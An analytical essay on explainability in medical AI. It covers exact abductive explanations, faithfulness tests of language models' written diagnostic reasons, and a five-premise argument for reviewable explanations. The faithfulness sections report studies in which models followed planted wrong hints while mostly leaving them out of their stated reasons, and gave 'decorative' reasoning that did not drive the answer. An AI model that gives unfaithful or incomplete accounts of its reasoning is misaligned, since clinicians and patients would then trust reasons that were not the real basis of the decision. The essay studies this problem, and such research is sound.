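Clinicians often ask for reasons they already recognise. Those interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (2019) all wanted to see features that fit current evidence-based practice. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) likewise want a model's outputs to be checkable against medical guidelines and to match how specialists reason. But they also describe networks that find patterns in scans that people often cannot see. Requiring every reason to be familiar would rule out a model that had discovered a real but unknown sign of cancer.

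This could happen with DiagramNet, whose explanations can contain only the murmur shapes that its developers wrote into it. If the network had learned a new and useful feature of heart sounds, that feature could affect its first guess, but the diagram would show the doctor a familiar shape instead.

The demand for clinical relevance is more reasonable if it applies to an explanation's terms and not to its conclusion. Suppose a model linked cerebral palsy to a particular finger movement that no textbook mentions. Because the movement is observable, clinicians could look for it in a video without believing that it mattered, and researchers could test whether it did by following the infants who showed it.

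A pattern that no one can see is harder to deal with, because it may have nothing to do with disease. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres. Models trained on scans from one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol were less accurate on scans from elsewhere. Their chance of ranking a more aggressive cancer above a less aggressive one fell by about five percentage points on average. Part of what such a model has learned may be a property of the scanner. A doctor needs results from other hospitals to determine this, because it cannot be determined from reading the scan.

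*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) proposes a demanding standard for any explanation that is to guide treatment. Several different kinds of model should agree on the relationship, the input should be one that can be changed to change the output, and the results of changing it in real patients should match the predictions. Whether a reason is familiar does not determine whether it meets this standard. In the pneumonia records, for example, asthma was associated with survival, but this relationship would fail the standard because giving patients asthma would not help them survive.

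According to the same paper, explanations that fall short may still help identify patients who look stable but are at risk. This fits the case of the eighth infant in Norway. The clinicians couldn't find a convincing reason for the high score, so they didn't diagnose cerebral palsy, but monitoring the infant more closely took little effort and was unlikely to do harm. An unexplained score would not justify giving the man on the stairs drugs that hinder clotting.

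## Diagnostic reasons written by language models

A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis in ordinary clinical language. For the man on the stairs, it might write that sudden severe pain, a new murmur and a family history of weak connective tissue point to a torn aorta. A cardiologist could check each of those facts in minutes, but nothing guarantees that they determined the model's answer.

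### How the text relates to the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating probabilities for the next token from all the text so far. The model produces both the diagnosis and the reasons this way, so their order matters. Reasons written after the diagnosis cannot have affected it. If the model writes the reasons first, which researchers call chain-of-thought, they become part of the text from which it calculates the diagnosis. They can then affect the diagnosis, but they might not, because the model still has the patient's record and may base the diagnosis on that alone.

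A sentence such as "The murmur suggests a torn aorta" is a claim about medicine. Unlike a formal abductive explanation, it guarantees nothing about the model's output, and it can be true even if the model would have given the same diagnosis without the murmur.

Researchers can still test whether written reasons are faithful by changing the input or the reasoning text and checking whether the answer changes. Few have done so in medicine. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the ways of scoring clinical reasoning and found that faithfulness was the least covered part. They identified one clinical study that removed reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed. A larger audit from August 2026 brings the number of such studies to at least two.

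### Changing a finding

Medical schools teach students to ask how a diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent or different, according to *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026). The same question can test a model. *MedEinst* (2026) contains pairs of patient records that differ in one decisive item. In one pair, the patients have the same symptoms and family history, but one has had a collapsed lung and the other a clot in a deep vein. The collapsed lung makes another collapse more likely, while the clot raises the suspicion of a clot in the lung. If a model relies on the patient's history, its diagnosis and its reasons should both change when that history changes.

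Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited multiple-choice medical questions by changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapping "mild" and "severe", or altering the patient's age or sex. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form. Llama 3.1, a small open model, still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug.

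They measured how often the answer changed and how often the new reasons mentioned the edited finding. These are the averages for 11 open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 and several models trained on medical text:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons mention the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasons do not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

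Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%, which they call decoupling, but this figure is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasons than it looks. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. If a patient's age has no bearing on the answer, a faithful explanation should leave it out. The figure combines such omissions with real errors, such as writing "acute" where the question has "chronic".

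The 16.6% is more troubling. The researchers ran the models without randomness, so any change in an answer came from the edit. Yet in about 85% of the cases where the answer changed, the new reasons did not mention the edited finding. A few of these omissions may be reasonable, since a model that had cited a fever might stop citing it once the patient no longer had one. The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged ten of them harmful. In one, changing the patient's age or sex led a model to classify a case resembling sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as non-urgent.

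A model that responds correctly to every edit may still not describe its reasons faithfully. The edits show that a finding affects the diagnosis, but not that the text explains how. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also separates faithfulness from the ability to name a realistic change to the patient that would make a different answer more appropriate. This is closer to a contrastive explanation, but the model proposes the change in words, without proof from a solver.

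### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

If a model's written steps lead it to an answer, damaging those steps should affect the answer. Xu and colleagues removed the final answer from a model's written text, then damaged the rest by cutting it in half, deleting a step, replacing a decisive word or reordering the steps. The model continued from the damaged version. For 11 of 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. GPT-4o stayed at 85%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model in the audit, stayed at 82%.

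The models could still see the question, so they may have ignored the damaged text and solved the problem again. If so, the text was unnecessary. In a separate comparison, nine of the open models did about as well answering directly as they did writing out their reasoning first.

Written reasoning may help models diagnose difficult cases even if it is superfluous in exam questions. In late 2026, another team asked newer models to make diagnoses from real case reports without a list of options. Gemini-3.8-Flash was right in about 54% of cases when it answered directly and 61% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The small model Qwen-3.5-4B improved from 23% to 43%.

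*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 100 exam questions, the model listed up to five reasoning steps, each quoting a phrase from the question. The researchers then blanked out one of these phrases at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

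They interpret this as a sign that the other steps were rationalisations, but the evidence could equally have been redundant. For example, removing any single finding from the toy patient with all four leaves the prediction unchanged, even though each finding belongs to some abductive explanation. The researchers would have had to remove several phrases together to distinguish a redundant reason from an irrelevant one, and they propose this for future work.

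Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, although overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points. The improvement rate looks high because the researchers calculated it only over the questions that a model had first answered wrongly, which numbered between 8 and 14 per model.

### Planting a hint

In a more convincing test from the same study, the researchers added a hint to each question saying which option was correct, and sometimes the hint was wrong. When it was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons. Claude mentioned a wrong hint about half the time but followed wrong hints about as often as the others.

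If removing a hint would change the answer, the hint is necessary in the formal sense, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete. Some researchers think this standard is too strict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper arguing that a model's written reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization". The stated reasons might be true, but a doctor would still want to know about the hint.

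Suppose the ambulance crew had written "probable heart attack" in the notes for the man on the stairs. A model could take its diagnosis from that remark but cite his ECG as the reason. The emergency doctor would seem to have two independent opinions, although the model had only repeated the crew's.

These results may not hold for current systems, because neither Afolabi and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026. Results also vary with the test. ChatGPT-5, Claude and Gemini were barely affected when the example questions always had the correct answer in position B, a pattern that had misled earlier models.

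### Right diagnoses with wrong reasons

Experts can also grade the reasons separately from the diagnosis. The best-known example is *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The researchers collected the records of 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India, and used 60 of them to test six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and Qwen 2. They report that the best model diagnosed patients correctly about 95% of the time, but that specialists found nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect.

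The specialists graded the reasons for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. The table gives the numbers of correct diagnoses and fully correct explanations for two of the models.

| Set-up | Gemini 2.0 Flash: diagnoses | Gemini 2.0 Flash: explanations | GPT-4o: diagnoses | GPT-4o: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 9 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| With records of earlier patients | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
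| With those records and two rounds of analysis | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| With those records and three rounds of analysis | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The gap is large even for such a small sample. The accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because 85% of the 160 patients had rheumatoid arthritis. If the 60 test patients had the same mix, a program that always gave that diagnosis would have been right 85% of the time, more often than several of the models were.

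The study also doesn't show that wrong reasoning led to the right diagnoses. In the prompt for the diagnosis, the researchers instructed the model to write only the diagnosis. A separate prompt, printed in the appendix, includes the diagnosis and a request for reasons based on twelve listed factors. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, the specialists graded justifications that the model wrote after the diagnosis had been made.

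One printed example suggests how a language model's diagnostic reasons could go wrong. The record of a 45-year-old woman ends with her doctor's final diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis, and Gemini listed "a prior diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis" among its reasons. It also treated pain that worsened with activity and eased with rest as evidence for the disease, although the prompt had described the opposite pattern as typical. The specialists were right to reject this explanation, but they graded its medical quality, not its faithfulness to the model's reasoning.

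Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, compared models' reasons with those of clinicians on a much larger scale. They used language models to turn published case reports into 14,489 diagnostic questions, each with the reasons the report's authors had given, and kept 897 for testing. Four doctors checked 100 of the cases and found the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93%. The main measure, reasoning recall, is the average share of the clinicians' reasons that also appear in the model's text:

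recall for one case = clinicians' reasons found in the model's text / all the clinicians' reasons

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest measured recall, at 64.2%. It gave the right diagnosis on 32% of single attempts and at least once in ten attempts for 48% of cases. OpenAI's o3 was more accurate, at 47% and 64.5%, but the researchers could not measure its recall because OpenAI did not release its full reasoning text. The reasons that models left out were often the ones that ruled out a common disease. One small model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, without considering that the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened when the patient's fever rose. In the case report, those details were the reasons for rejecting the infection in favour of adult-onset Still's disease, a rare inflammatory illness.

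Recall measures how many of the good reasons a model includes, but does not penalise bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant, and a model trained on clinicians' reasons correctly diagnosed schizophrenia and scored three out of three. But its text also cited a low blood level of an anti-rejection drug as evidence that the patient had not stopped taking it, when a low level is what one would expect if the patient had stopped. Longer texts also had higher recall, perhaps in part because they were more likely to include a matching reason by chance.

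A model with perfect recall could still be unfaithful, since it might recognise a disease in some other way and then give the reasons it has learned that clinicians usually give. Jiang and colleagues conclude that no checklist can measure faithfulness, because a checklist only checks what a model wrote, not why the model wrote it.

### What benchmarks of abductive reasoning measure

Researchers also use diagnosis to test abduction in Peirce's sense, by giving a model a patient's findings and asking it to infer the disease that explains them. Salimi and colleagues warn in their survey that higher accuracy on such tests doesn't necessarily mean a model is making a genuine explanatory inference. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), their later project, combines 27 datasets, several of them medical, and is the source of the late-2026 results on case reports above.

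The benchmark scores the final diagnosis against a reference answer. A separate language model grades the written reasoning on qualities such as how much of the evidence it uses and how thoroughly it compares candidate diagnoses. The researchers treat this reasoning only as text the model produced, not as a record of its internal computation. A high diagnostic score therefore means that the model often infers the right disease, but it doesn't show whether the reasons the model gives are the ones it used.

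These are the shares of correct diagnoses for the two strongest models on four medical tasks, each with 50 cases and without written reasoning:

| Task | How the model gets its evidence | GPT-5.6-Luna | Gemini-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | All at the start | 62% | 54% |
| VivaBench | By asking for it | 52% | 58% |
| MedQDx | By asking for it | 40% | 34% |
| Med-Inquire | By asking for it | 22% | 44% |

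The tasks use different cases, so having to ask questions may not be the only reason for the lower scores. The researchers also turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning in the last three tasks, so the models could probably do better in normal use. The models' questions became less relevant as the interviews went on. Across all tasks of this kind, the share of relevant actions fell from 52% to 25% for Gemini and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna, partly because harder cases lasted longer.

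To diagnose the man on the stairs correctly, the doctor had to revise the working diagnosis after hearing the murmur. Only one task in AbductionBench presents evidence in a fixed sequence, and it concerns cyberattacks. In 78.5% of attempts at that task, the models named the same attacker at every stage. Jiang and colleagues describe similar evidence from medicine, a test of 21 leading models on 29 standard cases. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the early stages, where they tended to settle on one disease too soon.

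### Using written reasons as arguments

A doctor can sometimes use a model's written reasons without knowing whether they caused its answer. If the reasons are that the man has a new murmur and that a murmur with sudden chest pain can mean a torn aorta, the doctor can check them against the patient and medical knowledge by listening to his chest, confirming that the link is real, and ordering a scan. A language model can also use the murmur and the family history if they are in the notes, whereas FAST-NSTEMI doesn't take either as an input.

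Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, and they accept that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer. Doctors' notes have a similar limitation. Medical educators grade them as evidence of reasoning, but a doctor may recognise a disease at once and write down the reasons later.

Written reasons can be more accurate than the answer beside them. In *Large Language Models in Medical Term Classification and Unexpected Misalignment* (2023), GPT-4 often answered "yes" and then gave reasons that implied "no". Results improved significantly when the researchers took the answer from the reasons instead. GPT-4 is now an old model, but it is still worth checking whether a model's answer matches its reasons. In AbductionBench, wrong answers tended to follow reasoning that contained unresolved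 contradictions from its first steps.

Reading a model's reasoning can also help to locate a mistake. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested DeepSeek R1, which diagnosed 93% of the cases correctly, and looked for familiar human errors in its reasoning on the cases it got wrong. The paper acknowledges that attributing human errors to a language model is speculative.

An argument for one diagnosis is less informative if a model could have argued equally well for another. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, a group of models produced an average of six distinct lines of reasoning per case when estimating risk. At the first visit, they proposed an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per case. A doctor who sees only one model's argument won't know about the others. Asking a model for its best argument for each serious alternative would be closer to a differential diagnosis, and might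 have put aortic dissection on the list before anyone heard the murmur.

Citations need checking too, because a model can be right without using the evidence supplied to it. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), Mistral Large answered 42 of 104 questions correctly even though the documents retrieved for it were irrelevant. A reference beside such an answer could appear to support it without doing so. Fluent reasons can also persuade people of a wrong diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that this effect is weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

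Omissions are harder to catch, because a doctor can confirm every fact in a paragraph without noticing what is missing. Jiang and colleagues describe a test in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety, such as warning against a dangerous treatment. A model could use only true statements to argue that the man on the stairs had a heart attack, yet fail to mention that the usual drugs could kill him if his aorta had torn.

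## The argument that predictions affecting lives need reviewable explanations

The reasons that a language model writes can all be true and still omit the fact that matters most to the patient. People disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that no one should act on a prediction that affects a patient's life unless an expert can check the reasons for it. Their case has five premises:

1. An accurate model can be right for reasons that will fail on some patients.
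2. The harm falls on a person and may be irreversible.
3. The clinician is answerable for the decision and owes the patient reasons.
4. An expert who sees the model's reasons can detect such failures.
5. No cheaper safeguard does as well.

Therefore, predictions that affect lives need reviewable explanations. A reviewable explanation is one that a qualified person can check against the patient and medical knowledge in time to act on it.

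Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) come close to this argument in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They conclude that omitting explanations from clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine, and that good performance is enough only where no explanation is possible. That exception could be wide, because no one can yet compute exact explanations for the large networks that read medical scans.

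Premises 1 and 2 describe a danger, and premise 3 adds a duty that would exist even if the model never failed. Premises 4 and 5 present explanations as the right remedy, and most of the disagreement is about these two premises.

### Right for reasons that will fail

The best-known example is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s project behind it, which aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they gave the higher risk score to the patient who died in 86% of comparisons with a survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

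The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The records supported this only because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. More testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had been in intensive care too.

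The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks anyway, because there might be similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care. The project used logistic regression instead, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

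This history is good evidence for premise 1 but weaker evidence for premise 4, because the researchers found the asthma rule by reading a different, simpler model rather than by explaining a neural network's predictions. They also read it only once, as a general rule, before any patient was at risk.

The other standard example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The scores below are the chance that the network ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it.

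| Test X-rays | Score |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training data | 0.815 |

The network looked much better on the pooled X-rays than at either institution alone because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from NIH. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, scored 0.861. A network could easily learn to do this, since a similar network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two institutions.

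Zech and colleagues then tested this account by building training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at both institutions or ten times as common at one. With the tenfold difference, the networks did better on new X-rays from the same two institutions and worse on those from Indiana. They still scored well above chance in Indiana, so they had learned something about the disease as well as the hospital. That score is imprecise, though, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

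Both examples are old, and neither model resembles the best current ones, but the problem persists. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models built during the pandemic lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, report that some of these models relied on details such as the letter "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray. They also describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. Such visits may well predict death, but they could stop doing so if the hospital changed its visiting rules.

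In 2026, Borra and colleagues described prostate-scan models that did worse on scans from other manufacturers' machines. The language models that followed planted hints, mostly without mentioning them, are more worrying, because such a model will look excellent as long as the doctor who wrote the notes was right.

Premise 1 is secure because it requires only that such failures can happen. How often they happen is less clear. Zech and colleagues found no significant drop in performance in two of their five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* points out that researchers often test an algorithm only on patients from the source that supplied its training data, in which case they would not find out whether it fails on patients from elsewhere.

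### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Premise 2 is the reason medicine might need a stricter rule than other uses of machine learning. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements, where errors do little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative could be too many. The paper therefore allows black boxes in such decisions only if they are absolutely necessary, and says they probably never are.

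But a patient can also die because a doctor ignored a correct prediction. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of scurvy. Citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors before anyone knew how it worked. More sailors would have died if the fruit had been refused until someone could explain it.

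The harm a wrong prediction can do depends on what a clinician does with it. If a model wrongly reports a heart attack in a man with a torn aorta, and the doctor gives him anti-clotting drugs, he may die. If another model wrongly warns an emergency dispatcher that someone is in cardiac arrest, the dispatcher first asks the caller again whether the person is breathing. Both predictions affect lives, but Premise 2 makes a strong case for checking the reasons only behind the first, because following it could be fatal if it is wrong. The case for checking the second is weak, since ignoring a correct warning is far more dangerous than following a wrong one.

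### What the clinician owes the patient

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts two views of when a clinician may use an opaque model's output. The Explanation View requires the clinician to have an explanation of why the model produced that output. The Validation View requires only that the tool has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient make together, because patients need enough information to form their own preferences.

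The main example comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (Bjerring and Busch, 2020). An opaque model ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer, puts removing both breasts first, and lists the side effects. The patient will want to know why this is better than a smaller operation, and the doctor can only reply that the model is usually right. Bjerring and Busch argue that if such models become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation to follow them, even though nobody can meaningfully understand how they work. The obligation to be accurate would then conflict with the obligation to give reasons.

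Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, think that this conflict is smaller than it looks. In their view, the patient needs to understand the treatments, not the algorithm. They think a system threatens her autonomy when it offers only one option, so they would have it rank several and give the risks of each. They also point out that the output never determines what to do. If a model predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may cite safety as the reason to give antibiotics at once, while another, also citing safety, may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

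Their reply works for the breast-cancer patient if medical research already explains why the larger operation suits people like her. The doctor can then give her those reasons, and the model has only drawn attention to them. The reply fails if the published evidence favours the smaller operation and only the model supports the larger one, because the doctor then has no reasons to give her without knowing the model's. The doctor could still tell her that a well-tested program recommends the larger operation and that no one knows why, and some patients would accept that.

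Being responsible for a decision is different from being able to explain it. Abgrall and colleagues ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they don't fully understand. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors already do this with MRI scanners. A radiologist who misreads a scan is still responsible for the error, whatever the physics behind the scanner. Amann and colleagues (2020) say that a patient consenting to a scan needs to know the core principles and the risks, but not every detail. They suggest that a doctor using an opaque model should at least be able to say what it takes as input, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor can do this without explaining any single prediction.

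Doctors cannot fully explain their decisions either. Abgrall and colleagues note that decisions about whom to admit to intensive care often involve intuition or unconscious bias, and they report the complaint that AI is held to a double standard. The complaint is partly fair, since doctors too may write down their reasons only after deciding.

A model can reach many patients, which is still a good reason to ask more of it than of a doctor. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note that hospitals can deploy the technology very quickly across a large population. Every hospital that uses a model shares its blind spots, whereas one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, and a colleague with different habits may catch the error.

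Premise 3 therefore supports a narrower claim than the argument needs. The clinician owes the patient reasons for the decision, but these must include the reasons for the model's prediction only when no other reasons would justify the decision.

### Whether an expert would see the failure

Suppose the pneumonia model had been small enough for exact explanations, and it rated a young woman with asthma as low risk. The abductive explanation for her rating might be "asthma, under 50 and normal blood pressure". A lung specialist would question the first item, which illustrates premise 4.

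Now suppose that being under 50 with normal blood pressure were enough for the model to predict low risk. The explanation would list only those two facts and would look reassuring. Sending her home would still be a mistake, because the model did not treat her asthma as raising her risk. To notice the error, the specialist would have to think of her asthma, which the explanation doesn't mention.

Other errors don't show in the explanation. Amann and colleagues distinguish random errors, which come from noise and mistakes in the data, from systematic errors, which come from bias. An expert might recognise a systematic error such as the asthma rule. But if the laboratory has swapped two blood samples, "raised troponin" still looks like a sensible reason for predicting a heart attack, even though the result belongs to another patient.

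These difficulties arise even when the explanation is exact. Most explanations in clinical tools are approximate, and in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that the usual hopes for them are misplaced. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the criticism, such explanations may help people study a model in general but are a poor basis for judging the prediction for one patient. Users often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense in that case, so they fall back on intuition.

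Heat maps illustrate why experts need explanations they can review. Holm describes an "interpretability gap", in which a heat map marks an area of the lung but does not show what in that area affected the output. The clinician probably assumes it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. A map centred on a patch of infected lung seems to confirm that the model detected the infection, but the model may have responded to something else nearby. The map would then make the clinician more confident without making the prediction any safer.

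Cinà and colleagues accept this for images, since a single pixel means nothing on its own, but they argue that health records are different. If the explanation picks out a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor knows what those are and can judge whether they should matter. The doctor might also notice that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. This reply is good but incomplete, because a doctor who understands every feature in a SHAP chart can still be misled if the chart ranks them in the wrong order.

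Two further objections apply to explanation programs in general. Durán and Jongsma argue that a program that explains an opaque model is usually opaque too, so the user has only swapped one black box for another. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) warns that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. According to Holm, Rudin reasons that an after-the-fact explanation "must be wrong" because it misrepresents how the model reached its output. Holm compares such explanations to the ideal gas law, which is also a simplification but still helps people understand real gases. The comparison shows that simplified explanations can be useful, but not that the current ones are. Holm admits that they don't yet meet the standard of a validated scientific model.

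Both objections are weak against exact abductive explanations, because these don't simplify the model and anyone with a copy of it can check them. But they are practical only for fairly small models, which are the ones a hospital could most easily replace with a readable model.

Premise 4 is thus plausible when the explanation is exact, the features mean something to a doctor and the fault is a fact that should not be on the list. Outside those conditions it is doubtful. Whether real clinicians catch more errors is a question for experiments, and the 2020 paper's lead author has since acknowledged evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, in Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), *To explain or not to explain?*

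### Whether something cheaper would do

The main alternative to explaining a model's predictions is testing their accuracy. Pierce and colleagues describe the philosopher Alex London's 2019 argument that accuracy may be enough in many cases. Doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why, and patients took aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. It would therefore be odd to forbid a well-tested model because no one can explain it.

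*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), quoted by Pierce and colleagues, objects to the comparison with drugs because the mechanism of aspirin stays the same over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, while people choose how an algorithm works. A developer can easily remove the first difference by freezing a model after testing it. The second is more important because a developer can often choose a more understandable model, whereas no one could have designed aspirin to be understandable.

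Cinà and colleagues add that hospitals treat some tools differently from drugs. For example, only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because someone has to recognise when it is going wrong. They also argue that a hospital can have both testing and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice, and can soon be out of date. An explanation might show that a model is medically implausible before anyone pays for a trial.

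A trial can also show that an accurate model doesn't help in practice. The 2022 paper by Amann, Vetter and colleagues examines a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of arrests without help. The system alone recognised more, and faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't, because they rarely acted on the alerts.

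The lack of explanations may be part of the reason, since dispatchers couldn't see which words had triggered an alert. False alarms may be another cause. Arrests make up less than 1% of calls, so 10,000 calls would include fewer than 100 of them. If the system wrongly flagged 2% of the other calls, it would produce about 200 false alarms. Dispatchers might then have learned to ignore the alerts even if they had come with explanations. The trial only tested the system without explanations, so it can't separate the two causes.

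Durán and Jongsma offer a more general account of why testing can justify trust. Under what they call computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe a model's result if the model is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for reliability includes:

- comparison with known solutions and with experimental data
- checks that the results don't depend on quirks of the model
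- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's result without seeing inside the model. They add that acting on the result takes further deliberation about the risks and what the patient wants.

The difficulty for this account is that a model can be reliable for most patients and unreliable for the one in the room. Suppose a model is right for 98% of patients without asthma and 40% of those with it, and that 5% of patients have asthma:

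overall accuracy = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951

A doctor who knew only the model's overall accuracy would trust it for a patient with asthma, even though it is wrong for most such patients. Testers should report accuracy for each group separately, but they have to think of each group first, and the worry in the 1990s was about groups that no one had thought of.

For the X-ray models, though, testing did everything that explanations are supposed to do in this argument. Zech and colleagues discovered the failure by trying the network in Indiana and comparing the scores, without needing a doctor to look at a heat map. A hospital can find such a problem by testing a model on its own past patients before clinicians see any predictions. The same test would have missed the asthma problem if that hospital also sent its asthma patients to intensive care.

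Rudin's proposal is to use models that people can read from the start, and Caruana and colleagues give the best evidence for it. They returned to the pneumonia data with a model of this form:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a fixed starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a coloured grid. The model adds these values, so a reader who has seen every curve and grid has seen the whole model. The researchers compared it with other methods at predicting pneumonia deaths and hospital readmission within 30 days, using the same ranking score as before.

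| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| The readable model | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model was the most accurate on the first task and practically tied for the best on the second. The researchers could also see in it what the 1990s team had feared. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because patients with these conditions received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert could delete or redraw each curve, but could not work out the correct asthma curve from the data, because they included few patients whose asthma had been ignored.

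Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, and these results support that view, though they come from records with named features. Amann and colleagues maintain in their 2020 paper that traditional interpretable methods perform worse than neural networks for many uses. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, which warns against requiring after-the-fact explanations, lists image recognition and genetic prediction as areas where people think black boxes perform better. No one has yet built a model of 56 curves, the size of the pneumonia model, that reads chest X-rays as well as a large network does.

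Rudin objects to premise 5, not to review itself. A panel of specialists could spend a week on the 56 curves and grids, correct the dangerous ones and leave the emergency doctor with much less to check. This takes less work than explaining every prediction, and people found the asthma problem this way both times.

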